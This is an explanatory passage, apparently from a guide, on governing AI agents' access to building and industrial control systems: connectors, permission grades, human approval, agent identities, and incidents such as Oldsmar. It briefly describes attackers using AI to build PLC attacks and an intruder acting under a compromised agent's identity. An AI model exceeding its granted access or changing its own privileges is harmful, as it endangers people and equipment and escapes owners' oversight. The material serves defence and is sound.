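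Limes heard from another European firm that December about a similar lockout. The victims believed the intruders had used a temporary gateway that builders installed during construction and nobody removed at handover. Such connections can accumulate over a building's life. KODE Labs, which has a commercial interest in the problem, claims that most facility managers can't say how many vendors have remote access to their building, because the list grew one purchase at a time over 15 years. Before adding an agent, an owner should find those connections and close any that are no longer needed.

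## What access agents have to industrial control networks

Industrial plants have used AI for years, mostly as predictive models that read sensor data and estimate, for instance, when a machine will need repair. Language models arrived later and mostly stayed in the business network, as CISA's December 2025 guidance describes, but several newer products extend beyond it. Siemens sells an agent that writes control code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and some connectors let a general-purpose assistant read live values in a plant and, if the owner allows it, change them.

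### AI uses at each Purdue level

CISA lists no AI that takes actions at level 0, where sensors and other field devices only supply the data that models learn from or check for unusual readings. At level 1, some newer PLCs and edge controllers (small computers near the equipment) run lightweight models trained in advance. These models can spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state.

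Models at level 2 check data from the supervisory systems for early signs of faults and alert operators. At level 3, they use historical data from the whole site to predict which machines need maintenance or to recommend actions to operators. Agents and language models appear at levels 4 and 5, where they help with business processes that overlap with engineering. Other AI at these levels compares data from the plant and the office network to find signs of an intrusion.

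Most of these uses need only read access. In one of CISA's examples, a company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead from sensor readings and maintenance records. CISA warns that the company could replace equipment too early, which would waste money but wouldn't move any machinery.

An agent at level 4 can still reach a pump if its connector can write to a supervisory system, so an access reviewer should record the lowest level at which the agent can change something.

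Some vendors now build AI into their devices, so a plant can also end up with AI that no one there granted access. These devices may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises owners to require details of AI features in the contract, ask whether the product can run without the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to turn the AI features off.

### Siemens' engineering agent

Engineers write a PLC's program on a workstation and then load it into the controller. In April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent for TIA Portal, the software its customers use for this work. Eigen writes PLC code, builds operators' screens and configures devices. *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions* (Stroh, 2026) reported that by June Eigen could also read electrical design files, add the devices it found there to a project, and generate a complete project from a plain-language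 description of a machine.

On 25 November 2026, Siemens extended Eigen to PCS 7, its control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Siemens says this version works in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant, and that engineers use their existing testing and approval procedures to decide what moves to production.

The limits on an agent's access are less clear for TIA Portal. Siemens expects engineers to review the results, but its product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, doesn't specify whose permissions the agent works under or whether it can load code into a controller. The page does list reading and writing parameters for drives, which control a motor's speed and torque. Writing directly to a connected drive could affect a running motor, whereas a change made only in the project waits until an engineer loads it. A buyer would need to ask Siemens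 which of these the agent does.

Where an engineer does load the code, safety depends on how well that engineer checks it. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a practitioner's blog post, reports Siemens's warning that it can't guarantee AI-generated PLC code is completely correct. In the post's own test project, its author made a small but serious mistake by leaving one "NOT" out of the logic for a conveyor motor, so the motor would run only when the start and stop signals were both on.

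Siemens claims that Eigen completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, so engineers may have much more code to review each day. Eigen checks its own output before presenting it and can generate tests for PLC code, but if the code is based on a wrong assumption about the machine, the tests may be too. A plant needs at least some tests from people who know the equipment.

An engineering agent sees sensitive material even without write access. CISA tells owners to prioritize protecting network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information, because these stay valuable to attackers for a long time. An engineering project can contain much of this information. Antomatix describes Eigen as a cloud service that connects to on-site engineering software, so whoever approves it also needs to decide which projects may leave the site. Siemens says that PCS 7 customers keep ownership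 of their data, but this doesn't determine where Siemens processes the data or how long it keeps copies.

### Connectors for live plant data

Ignition, from Inductive Automation, is software that collects readings from controllers, stores them and displays them to operators. It can also send values back to the equipment. Named values in Ignition are called "tags". For example, one tag might hold a tank's level and another might switch a pump on.

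Inductive Automation (2025) announced an official MCP connector for Ignition on 17 September 2025. An early version was available by 13 February 2026, when paul-griffith (2026) linked to it in *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?* on the company's forum.

Inductive Automation's official connector comes without any tools. According to *MCP Module Early Access*, users write their own scripts, which run when the agent calls them. One plant's agent might therefore only read tank levels, while another's can start pumps through the same connector. A reviewer can't judge an agent's access from the product's documentation and has to read the plant's scripts.

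Inductive Automation's sample configuration makes every tool in a project available to any client with an authenticated key. The company warns that this could clutter the model's context (the text it works from) and explains how to list individual tools instead. The broad setting also creates an access problem, because the agent gets access to any script an engineer later adds to the project for a different purpose.

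The faster set-up method uses an API key to create the connector's configuration. An owner should give the agent a different key, because an agent with the set-up key might be able to change which tools it can use.

Early users seem more interested in engineering work than in operating plants. In Inductive Automation's survey of people who downloaded the connector, about 80% were using agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts and building screens. Data analysis and troubleshooting were nearly as common. The company didn't report how many users had given an agent a tool that writes to live tags.

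Socket's package listing for *ignition-mcp* describes a ready-made connector with 43 tools, including ones for writing tags, administering the Ignition server and deploying operators' screens. The connector is read-only unless the owner explicitly enables writes. It has one maintainer, so a plant that depends on it should find out who would fix a security flaw.

Glama's *ignition-mcp* describes another connector with the same name, which can't read or write live values until the owner installs additional scripts on the Ignition server. An approval for "ignition-mcp" could refer to either product, so it should also state the developer and version.

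A connector from the automation company Nodeblue can read live tags and their history, and live writes are off by default. Its sample command for connecting to Ignition uses the username "admin". If an owner follows the example with a real administrator account, only the connector's setting may be preventing writes. A read-only Ignition account would still block writes if someone changed that setting.

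Nodeblue's founder, McCarthy, advertises the same connector in *Nodeblue* for live reading and writing, without mentioning the default. He also offers a connector for projects in Studio 5000, the engineering software for Rockwell's PLCs, and another that links control logic with tags from OPC, a family of standards for exchanging industrial data. The Studio 5000 connector appears to work from an exported project file, so it could explain a pump's control logic without being connected to the pump.

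The table shows what each product's published description says about access.

| Product | Reads live values | Works with control code | Sends commands to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen for TIA Portal | Unstated | Writes code for engineers to review | Unstated |
| Eigen for PCS 7 | Apparently not, since it works apart from the running plant | Writes control logic for engineers to approve | No, according to Siemens |
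| Official Ignition connector | If the owner writes a tool for it | Depends on the owner's tools | If the owner writes a tool for it |
| The ignition-mcp package on Socket | Yes | Manages Ignition projects; PLC code unstated | Yes, if the owner enables writes |
| Nodeblue's Ignition connector | Yes, once connected | Reads Ignition projects | Yes, if the owner enables writes |
| Nodeblue's Studio 5000 connector | Unstated | Reads PLC projects | None advertised |

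The defaults mostly fit CISA's account, in which language models analyse data and people operate the plant. But with the Ignition connectors, an engineer can give a read-only agent the ability to send commands by changing a setting or adding a script. If the plant reviewed the connector when it was read-only, the new access will go unreviewed unless the plant treats the change as a new access request.

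### AI control at the ENEOS chemical plant

AI has directly operated two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, and the AI comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. It isn't a language model, and it doesn't choose among tools or take requests from users.

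The valves are on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust them about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional automatic controls couldn't do this well enough.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how the companies introduced the AI. They first trained it on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI began controlling the valves itself only after this period.

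The first period of direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to ENEOS, no operator had to take over and the column made no substandard product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

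Fixed rules limit what the AI can do. The plant also kept its existing alarms, safety systems and interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of actions). Operators can stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system. The manager said the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

However, operators weren't always sure they were allowed to stop the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could. They were nervous because the AI was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. So 35 days without a takeover doesn't mean that nobody wanted one. A plant should tell operators in advance that they can stop an AI system without asking, and that they won't be blamed for spoiling a trial.

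Returning to the ordinary control system also means operating these two valves by hand, because that system couldn't manage them on its own. Google's data centres could fall back on automatic rules, but Yokkaichi needs operators who still know how to balance the column. CISA warns that people can lose manual skills when they rely on AI. After four years, some operators may have had little practice, and none of the companies' accounts mentions regular drills.

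The companies' accounts also differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. Its later account says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, a plant should decide beforehand whether a new version of a model keeps the old version's write access or gets it only after another period of human review.

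Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. This figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level in this column. All these results come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and neither company reports in these accounts how often the fixed limits blocked the AI's actions.

The Yokkaichi case is good evidence that a specialised controller can run a narrow process for years with less human involvement than CISA generally recommends. It only weakly supports giving a language-model agent write access through Ignition, because engineers could test the Yokkaichi AI on its one task for months, whereas an agent with a general tool for writing tags could receive a request that nobody had tested.

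### The August 2026 warning and exposed controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the US energy and environment agencies warned owners of Siemens S7 controllers that attackers were using AI to write programs for compromising poorly protected controllers in the United States (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The agencies said AI greatly reduces the expertise and time this takes. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

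The U.S. agencies warned about attackers using AI themselves and didn't describe anyone taking over an agent that a plant had installed. The activity was mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt equipment later. They didn't say who was responsible, although in July they had warned that hackers linked to Iran were targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, including Siemens (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

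The agencies advised owners to list all their S7 controllers, install security updates, and make sure none are accessible from the internet. They also advised owners to strengthen access controls and monitor for unauthorised activity. NSA (2026) extended the general advice to all PLC owners because attackers were targeting other manufacturers' equipment too.

Some owners may not know that their controllers are exposed, because a contractor or equipment installer set up the remote connection. The agencies asked owners who rely on such companies to send them the advisory and request the same protections.

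The agencies recommend that controllers accept programming connections only from authorised engineering workstations, but an agent such as Eigen works with the software on one of those workstations. If the agent could start loading a program onto a controller, this restriction wouldn't block it. The passwords and write protection that the agencies also recommend for controllers could still stop an unapproved change, provided the engineer enters the password and doesn't store it where the agent can use it.

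The number of exposed controllers is harder to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) links to an October 2023 story whose headline puts the number of industrial control systems exposed to the internet at nearly 100,000. The headline gives no counting method. The figure is not a reliable current count of PLCs, because it is more than three years old and "industrial control systems" can include other equipment. Totals also depend on which protocols the researchers scanned for and whether they excluded decoys that other researchers had set up to attract attackers.

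A count of exposed controllers could also miss the connectors that agents use. Ignition's official connector uses HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, so a scan for industrial protocols alone would miss it, even if its tools could start a pump. When owners list their PLCs, as the agencies advise, they should also list every connector that can reach one and check whether it accepts connections from the internet.

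## Deciding what an agent may read, propose and change

Most of the connectors described so far have one setting for reading and another for writing, which is too coarse for physical equipment. An owner may want an agent to suggest a new setpoint without applying it, or to apply it only within a range engineers have agreed on. The owner also has to decide which changes need a person's approval, because someone who has to approve every change may stop checking them.

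### Four grades of access

Read access is the lowest grade. An agent with only read access can't move equipment, but the Verkada breach showed how much harm someone can do just by viewing data.

An agent with permission to propose can also draft changes for a person to accept or reject. The agent doesn't need write access if people enter the accepted changes themselves, as operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant did at first. This is much safer than having a connector send the command when a person presses "approve". In that case, the connector's account has write access all the time, and the agent can change equipment unsupervised if someone turns off the approval step.

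An agent with bounded write access can act by itself, but fixed rules limit which devices it can change, to what values and how quickly. An agent with free write access can do anything its account can do. A connector that uses an administrator's account gives an agent free access, often without anyone having decided to grant it. Free access is hard to justify on working equipment, though it may suit a simulator or a test bench.

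Owners should decide separately for each device and function whether an agent may read data, propose changes or make them. For example, the same agent might read every sensor in a building, propose changes to the boiler schedule and adjust room temperatures within a set range.

### Narrowing what an agent can do

Within each grade, an owner can narrow the access further. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that least privilege has to cover the tools an agent can see, the details of each request, the data that comes back and the access the agent passes to other agents.

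The easiest way to restrict an agent is usually to limit its tools. An agent that adjusts heating can have a tool that sets room temperatures instead of one that writes to any point in the building. But the narrower tool may work on a server room as well as a meeting room, so the agent also needs a list of permitted devices. Some platforms can't store such a list. In KODE OS, for example, the documented limits on a role cover whole buildings, so an owner would have to enforce a device list somewhere else.

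Each value an agent can change needs a minimum and a maximum. Many devices also need a limit on how fast a value can change, because a sudden jump to a safe setting can be unsafe. Limits on individual devices can miss combined effects. If an agent raises 200 setpoints by one degree in the same minute, each change may be within its limit even though the total demand strains the heating plant. A cap on how many devices can change at once would prevent this.

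The connector can also remove or simplify data before the model receives it. An agent that adjusts ventilation needs a rough count of the people in a room, but not their badge numbers.

Giving a token an expiry time only partly keeps permissions from outlasting their purpose. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a token can still be valid after the agent has finished the task. If a contractor uses an agent to rebalance a ventilation system, the agent should lose access when the work ends, even if its token has a week left.

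Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, which should receive only the access their part needs. ASD's ACSC advises owners to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and to require that any access one agent delegates to another has an expiry time and is recorded. Owners can't assume that a product narrows access when agents delegate. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism for doing so in MCP's authorization process or in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service in which one agent calls another using permissions granted to its role.

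### Research on agent permissions

Researchers have built systems that enforce narrow permissions, but there is little evidence on how well these systems work in daily use. In one such system, AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, in which a year contains months and a month contains days. When an agent makes a request, AC4A works out which permissions the request needs and allows it only if the permissions the user has granted cover them all.

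In one demonstration of AC4A, a user gave an agent read access to a calendar for June. AC4A let the agent check June but blocked it from checking July or adding an event on 29 June. The same permissions applied when the agent used the calendar's web page instead of its API, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent saw them.

A building could have a similar tree of floors, rooms and devices, but in AC4A, permission for a parent covers everything beneath it, including branches that a developer adds later. An agent with write access to a whole floor would automatically gain control of a laboratory fan that someone connected there next year. Owners who use a system like this should grant write access to individual devices.

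Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. AC4A blocked the requests they chose, but the demonstrations don't show how often it would block legitimate work. AC4A also depends on the application's developer to state correctly which permissions each request needs. If the developer lists a command that restarts a controller as needing only read access, AC4A will let a read-only agent restart the controller.

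AC4A makes it hard to set limits on values, which are important for equipment. To let an agent make purchases under $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. A temperature range would need the same workaround. Permissions also last until someone removes them, and removing one may not end the access if another permission covers the same resource. AC4A doesn't determine which permissions an agent should have.

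Progent, another research system, can restrict the details of a request, such as who may receive an email, so it suits temperature limits better. However, Sharma and Grossman note that each of its rules applies to a single tool. If two tools can change the same setpoint, the owner has to set the limit on both and could easily forget one.

Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of security mechanism against seven requirements, which include narrowing access as agents delegate tasks and checking each request outside the model. They found at least substantial solutions to six of the requirements, mostly within a single organisation. No mechanism more than partly addressed the seventh, which is limiting what an agent can learn by combining information from sources it is allowed to read separately. For example, occupancy counts and a room-booking calendar may each seem harmless, but together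 they can show that a particular employee is alone in the building.

These ratings are judgments about published work, not test results. Two reviewers scored all 70 combinations independently, then resolved the nine on which they disagreed. Their assessment of MCP is still useful to anyone approving a connector. They found that MCP's authorization process checks each request's token and permissions but has no rules about the values in a request or the order of requests. An owner could therefore set up MCP authorization correctly and still have no limit on the temperature an agent can choose.

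Agents can also affect equipment through each other. Suppose a heating agent writes a note each evening saying which floors are empty, and a security agent reads it to decide which doors to lock. The heating agent has no access to doors, but a mistake in its note could leave one unlocked. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such links before deployment. The method connects two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly, and keeps only the connections whose potential impact exceeds a threshold the owner sets. It identifies possible influence, which may never cause a problem in practice, and the paper's worked example is only illustrative. Even without the mathematics, an owner can list what each agent writes and which other agents read it.

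### The dispute over write access

Government advice is more cautious than the products now on sale. ASD's ACSC recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, and CISA recommends limiting active control without a person in the loop.

ASD's ACSC wrote its guide for IT environments and refers readers to CISA's guide for AI governance in OT. CISA doesn't rule out active control by AI, but where AI is changing control logic, it suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to determine when a person must step in. It opposes letting language models make safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

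Companies that use autonomous control cite the savings they have reported at sites such as Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi plant, and the fixed limits on what the AI could do there. But neither of those systems was a language model.

The savings also don't show how much write access itself contributed, since Google had already reported large savings when people applied the AI's recommendations. Write access does clearly save effort. A system that chooses new settings every five minutes, as Google's did, makes 288 decisions a day, and requiring a person to approve each one would defeat much of the purpose of automation. The case for write access is therefore strongest where equipment needs frequent, small adjustments.

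For such adjustments, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If fixed rules outside the model limit the agent's actions, the owner doesn't have to trust the model to choose well, and can instead consider what would happen if the agent always chose the worst combination of settings the rules allow. Bounded write access is reasonable even for an unreliable agent if the result would be a stuffy meeting room, but the agent should only propose changes if the result could be an injury or a ruined batch of medicine.

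This test is only as reliable as the owner's knowledge of the equipment. A safe range may become unsafe when someone changes a pump or starts using a room differently. Engineers therefore need to review the limits whenever the equipment or its use changes, even if the agent has not changed.

### The objection that tight permissions make agents useless

Much of an agent's value comes from handling requests that nobody planned for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this conflicts with least privilege. A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but the permissions an agent needs depend on the request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, which requires access only to that issue's comment box. The user then asks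 for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions.

When an agent moves to a second task, the safest approach is to erase what it has read and work out its permissions again, but then it loses information that could help with the new task. If it keeps the information, text from an untrusted source could influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem.

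Tight permissions can also backfire. Surapani and colleagues warn that developers will avoid the approved route if it is harder to use than the unapproved one. A facilities manager whose agent keeps failing might give it an administrator's password, leaving the building less secure than slightly broader permissions would have.

The objection is weaker for most building and plant work than for a general office assistant. An agent that adjusts heating does much the same job every day, so engineers can decide in advance which sensors and setpoints it needs. When an unusual request arises, the agent can propose a change instead of making it. It also helps if a refusal shows the user which permission was missing, as in AC4A, because the user can then add that one permission without giving the agent a broader role.

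AC4A can also use a language model to work out missing permissions and grant them automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode provides no security beyond a record of the permissions the agent added. On a building system, the agent would get any permission it lacked when it tried an action that required it.

Owners can check whether an agent's permissions are too tight by counting the legitimate requests those permissions block. Surapani and colleagues say that studies almost always leave out this figure, even though a system that refused everything would get a perfect score for preventing attacks. If an agent's log shows 30 refused requests in a month and engineers would have accepted 28 of them, the limits probably need changing.

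### An invented example: heating an office

In a hypothetical office building, an agent manages comfort and energy use. It can read 600 sensor values and the number of people in each area, but it can't view video. It can change 24 room temperature setpoints, but only between 20 and 24 °C and by at most 1 °C an hour. It has no access to doors or fire systems.

The table sets out these permissions and adds invented limits on tools, time and delegation.

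| | What the agent may do | What the owner should check |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | Read approved values and set a room's temperature | Neither tool accepts other commands |
| **Devices** | Read 600 sensors and change 24 setpoints | None of the 24 serves a server room, laboratory or medicine store |
| **Values** | 20 to 24 °C, changing by at most 1 °C an hour | Several small changes can't add up to more than 1 °C in an hour |
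| **Data returned** | Temperatures, equipment readings and occupancy counts | Counts don't reveal when one person is at work |
| **Time** | Access ends after three months unless the owner renews it | Temperature changes don't remain in force after access ends |
| **Delegation** | None | The agent can't share its credential with another agent |

Suppose all 24 rooms are at 20 °C and the agent wrongly decides to make them as warm as possible. The hourly limit means it needs at least three hours to reach 24 °C, even if it makes the first change immediately. Staff would probably complain before then. The worst likely results are discomfort and wasted energy, so this agent can reasonably make changes without asking first.

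That conclusion depends on the choice of rooms. A temperature of 24 °C makes a meeting room uncomfortable but could ruin a store of temperature-sensitive medicines. Somebody therefore needs to check the 24 setpoints against the current building, since the labels in the building management system may be years out of date.

The occupancy counts need more care than the temperatures. A count of 18 in an open-plan area reveals little about any individual, but a change from zero to one in a private office shows when a particular person arrived. The connector could report only whether a private office is in use, or combine several offices into one count. It should also keep the agent from sending the data elsewhere, because a burglar could use it to learn when the whole building is empty.

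The hourly limit still lets the agent raise and lower a setpoint all day, which could waste energy and wear out equipment. The owner could limit each setpoint to four changes a day. If a room needed a fifth change, or a temperature outside the range, the agent could propose it to the facilities manager.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Human approval is most useful when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and the person has time to consider the request. Surapani and colleagues recommend narrow permissions and logging for low-risk reading, automatic checks by the receiving system for medium-risk actions, and human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and permission changes. ASD's ACSC suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. When agents control equipment, their agreement offers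 little protection if they all rely on the same faulty sensor.

An action counts as reversible only if someone can undo both the command and its effects. A guard can relock a door in a second, but an intruder may already be inside. The table below applies these considerations to some common requests in a building, including several that the office agent could not make.

| Request | Can someone undo the effects? | Worst likely result | Time to decide | Who should decide |
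|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm a meeting room from 21 to 22 °C | Yes | Discomfort | Hours | The agent, within its limits |
| Set a meeting room to 26 °C | Yes | Discomfort and wasted energy | Hours | A facilities manager |
| Turn off the heating for a winter holiday | Not if pipes freeze | Flooding | Days | A facilities manager |
| Unlock an outside door for a visitor | Not if the person is an intruder | Theft or violence | Minutes | A guard who has checked the visitor |
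| Stop a laboratory's ventilation | Not if someone inhales fumes | Serious injury | Hours, if planned | Laboratory staff, using their own controls |
| Shut down a dangerously overheating boiler | Not after an explosion | Deaths | Seconds | The safety system |

Human approval can't make every action safe. A person may take minutes to respond, so a boiler's emergency shutdown has to stay with the safety system.

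Requiring approval for every action also creates problems. If the office agent changes each of its 24 setpoints four times a day, it sends 96 requests a day. One person approving requests for five such buildings would receive 480, or one every three minutes around the clock.

Guidance on alarms gives a rough idea of whether a person could handle the requests. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, describes an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for an operator, one every five minutes as manageable, and one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding. By that standard, 96 requests spread over 24 hours would be acceptable, but 480 would exceed the manageable rate.

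The real workload would probably be worse, because offices mostly need adjustments during the day. If 480 requests arrived over ten hours, the reviewer would get one every 75 seconds on average. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take four hours a day. EEMUA's figures are also for control room operators responding to alarms, whereas a facilities manager has other work and must judge whether each change is sensible.

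Someone with this many requests may start approving them without reading them. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to this, and to people granting broad permissions to avoid being asked again. They don't report a measured rate at which this begins, and they call the right number of requests an open research question. CISA similarly says that false alarms add to operators' mental workload and can lead to further mistakes.

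Rare mistakes are particularly hard for a human reviewer to catch. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, someone reviewing 480 a day would see a harmful one about every two days, among hundreds of routine requests. Approval might then provide little protection, even though the organisation would have a record of a person authorising every change.

It would be better for an engineer to approve the temperature range once and for the agent to ask only about exceptions. If one change in 50 were outside the range, five buildings would produce about ten requests a day. The manager could consider each one carefully and review a summary of the routine changes later.

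The approval request also has to contain enough information. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the exact action, its target and values, and the sources that influenced it. They also recommend letting the person narrow or edit the request, as well as accept or refuse it. A manager can check a request such as "Raise room 3.12 from 22 to 26 °C until 17:00, following a message from a visitor", but has almost nothing to check in "Improve comfort on floor 3?" The approval system should take the room and temperature from the command it will send, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

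Approvals should expire too. If an agent proposes more heating at 9:00 and the manager approves it at 14:00, the room may already be too warm. If nobody answers in time, the office agent can leave the setpoint alone, but with some equipment, waiting can cause damage.

### The cost of waiting for approval

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) studies an agent that can reboot a live industrial process when it suspects an intruder. The researchers, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a software replica of a small network with three supervisory computers, two programmable logic controllers and two water tanks. They trained the agent, which isn't a language model, by reinforcement learning.

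Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset the process for one tank, or reset everything. A reset removes the intruder's access to that part of the system but can interrupt operations, so the agent has to weigh the harm from an intruder against the disruption from a reset.

Le and Stadler gave each outcome a penalty in points. The penalty is 10 points for every 30 seconds that a tank process stays disrupted by an intruder, 3 for resetting the process, 2 for resetting a computer, and 12 for resetting everything.

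They didn't test an agent that waits for a person's approval, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If approval took five minutes, a disrupted tank process would lose 100 points during the wait, compared with 3 for an immediate reset. If the person then always made the right decision and the intruder didn't return, resetting immediately would lose fewer points on average whenever the chance of disruption was above about 3%. The agent should therefore reset the process even when it probably hasn't been disrupted, as long as the chance is above that threshold.

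A higher penalty for resetting would change the answer. If interrupting the process ruined a batch of product and carried a penalty of 300 points, an immediate reset would have the lower expected penalty only when the chance of disruption was above 75%. The researchers chose their penalties for a model of two water tanks and left operational safety for future work. A plant would need to estimate the harm an unnecessary reset could do there before letting an agent decide whether to reset.

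The study is also limited evidence that an agent could make these decisions well in a real plant. The best version performed almost as well as a comparison agent that could see everything happening in the network. But *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that it relied on a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have. The researchers didn't test it on other networks or against other types of attack.

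A plant can set different rules for different resets. Engineers could require approval to restart the controllers but let an agent restart a spare operator screen immediately, if they have confirmed that the process can run without it. They would also need to limit how often the agent can restart the screen, so that repeated false alarms don't leave operators without it.

Plants can also speed up approval. Pogorelec suggests showing staff the estimated probability that an intruder has reached each computer, which wouldn't require an agent that can reset anything. Operators who had watched that estimate rise might decide in one minute instead of five. By the study's figures, this would cut the penalty for waiting while a tank is disrupted from 100 points to 20.

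## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The limits in the office example apply to one heating agent with 24 setpoints. To enforce them, the building management system must be able to tell that agent apart from the facilities manager, a contractor's software and any other agent added later. That depends on whose credential the agent presents.

### Whose login the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use a person's login, such as the facilities manager's. The agent then has all of her rights, including any over doors or alarms, and gains more whenever she does. The building system records her name for every change, so nobody can tell later whether she lowered a setpoint or the agent did. If she leaves and IT closes her account, the agent stops working. One advantage of borrowed logins is that if each user's requests run under that user's own account,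 a temporary worker can't use the agent to do anything the worker couldn't do directly.

A shared service account, whose password several programs use, loses that advantage. The account needs enough rights for the most demanding program, so the others get those rights too. Changing the password interrupts every program at once, so administrators tend to put it off. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations share them among agents or never change them. In its hypothetical example, an intruder compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look normal, which delays detection.

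If the heating agent has its own identity, it can be given access to only 24 setpoints, and the owner can withdraw that access without affecting anyone else. But a separate identity doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem. The system must also identify who asked for a change, and should allow it only if both that person and the agent have permission to make it. When an agent runs overnight with no user present, only its own permissions limit it.

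The agent's identity can also fail to reach the equipment, because an MCP connector uses its own credential for the building system. An owner can prevent this by creating a separate building-system account for each agent and having the connector use the matching one.

### Oldsmar's shared password

On the morning of 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, noticed someone controlling his computer remotely. He assumed it was his supervisor, since staff often connected that way. That afternoon the pointer moved again for several minutes, and the setpoint for sodium hydroxide (lye) rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The plant used small amounts of lye to control acidity, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator restored the setting immediately.

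The county sheriff announced an intrusion three days later. He said the water would have taken at least a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change. Within a week, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory describing unauthorised access by unidentified attackers. In a warning to their own water suppliers, Massachusetts regulators reported that the plant's computers shared one password for remote access and appeared to be connected to the internet without a firewall. The city disabled the remote access program.

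In 2023, Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the episode, called it a "non-event". He said the FBI had concluded that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it himself by accident. The FBI said publicly only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. That statement does not rule out a break-in, but without a confirmed intrusion, Oldsmar is poor evidence of an attack on a water plant.

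The shared password made it harder to tell who had connected, because a supervisor, a former employee and a stranger would all have left the same login record. Separate accounts would have shown whose credential to investigate, though they wouldn't have proved who was at the keyboard. They could also have helped the operator that morning, if his screen had shown which account was connecting. An AI agent using the same password would have been another possible cause.

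The control system accepted a value 111 times the normal one, and a fixed maximum would have blocked it no matter who made the change.

### Issuing and registering an identity

To give the heating agent an identity, an administrator creates a cryptographic key for it. ASD's ACSC recommends giving every agent its own keys or certificates (a certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named holder). The agent proves its identity by signing a message with the key, so it never has to send the key. The key is safest in a managed identity service or a security chip, where the agent's software can use it but can't copy it. Two agents that run on the same AI model in different buildings need separate identities because they need different permissions.

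ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. This proof may not cover a model in a vendor's cloud, because the vendor can replace the model without changing the code on the owner's machine. The owner should ask the vendor to announce model changes, and should review the agent's access when one happens.

Next, the administrator adds the agent to a registry, which links each identity to an authorised role. The heating agent's entry might list its 24 setpoints, its connector, the person responsible for it and an end date in three months. ASD's ACSC advises regularly comparing the registry with the agents running. A running agent with no entry may be unauthorised. If an entry has no running agent, someone may have forgotten to withdraw a credential.

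MCP has three ways to register client software with an authorization server. An administrator can register the client in advance. The client can identify itself with a web address where its developer publishes the client's details. The client can also register itself, but the July 2026 revision of MCP keeps this method only for compatibility with older servers.

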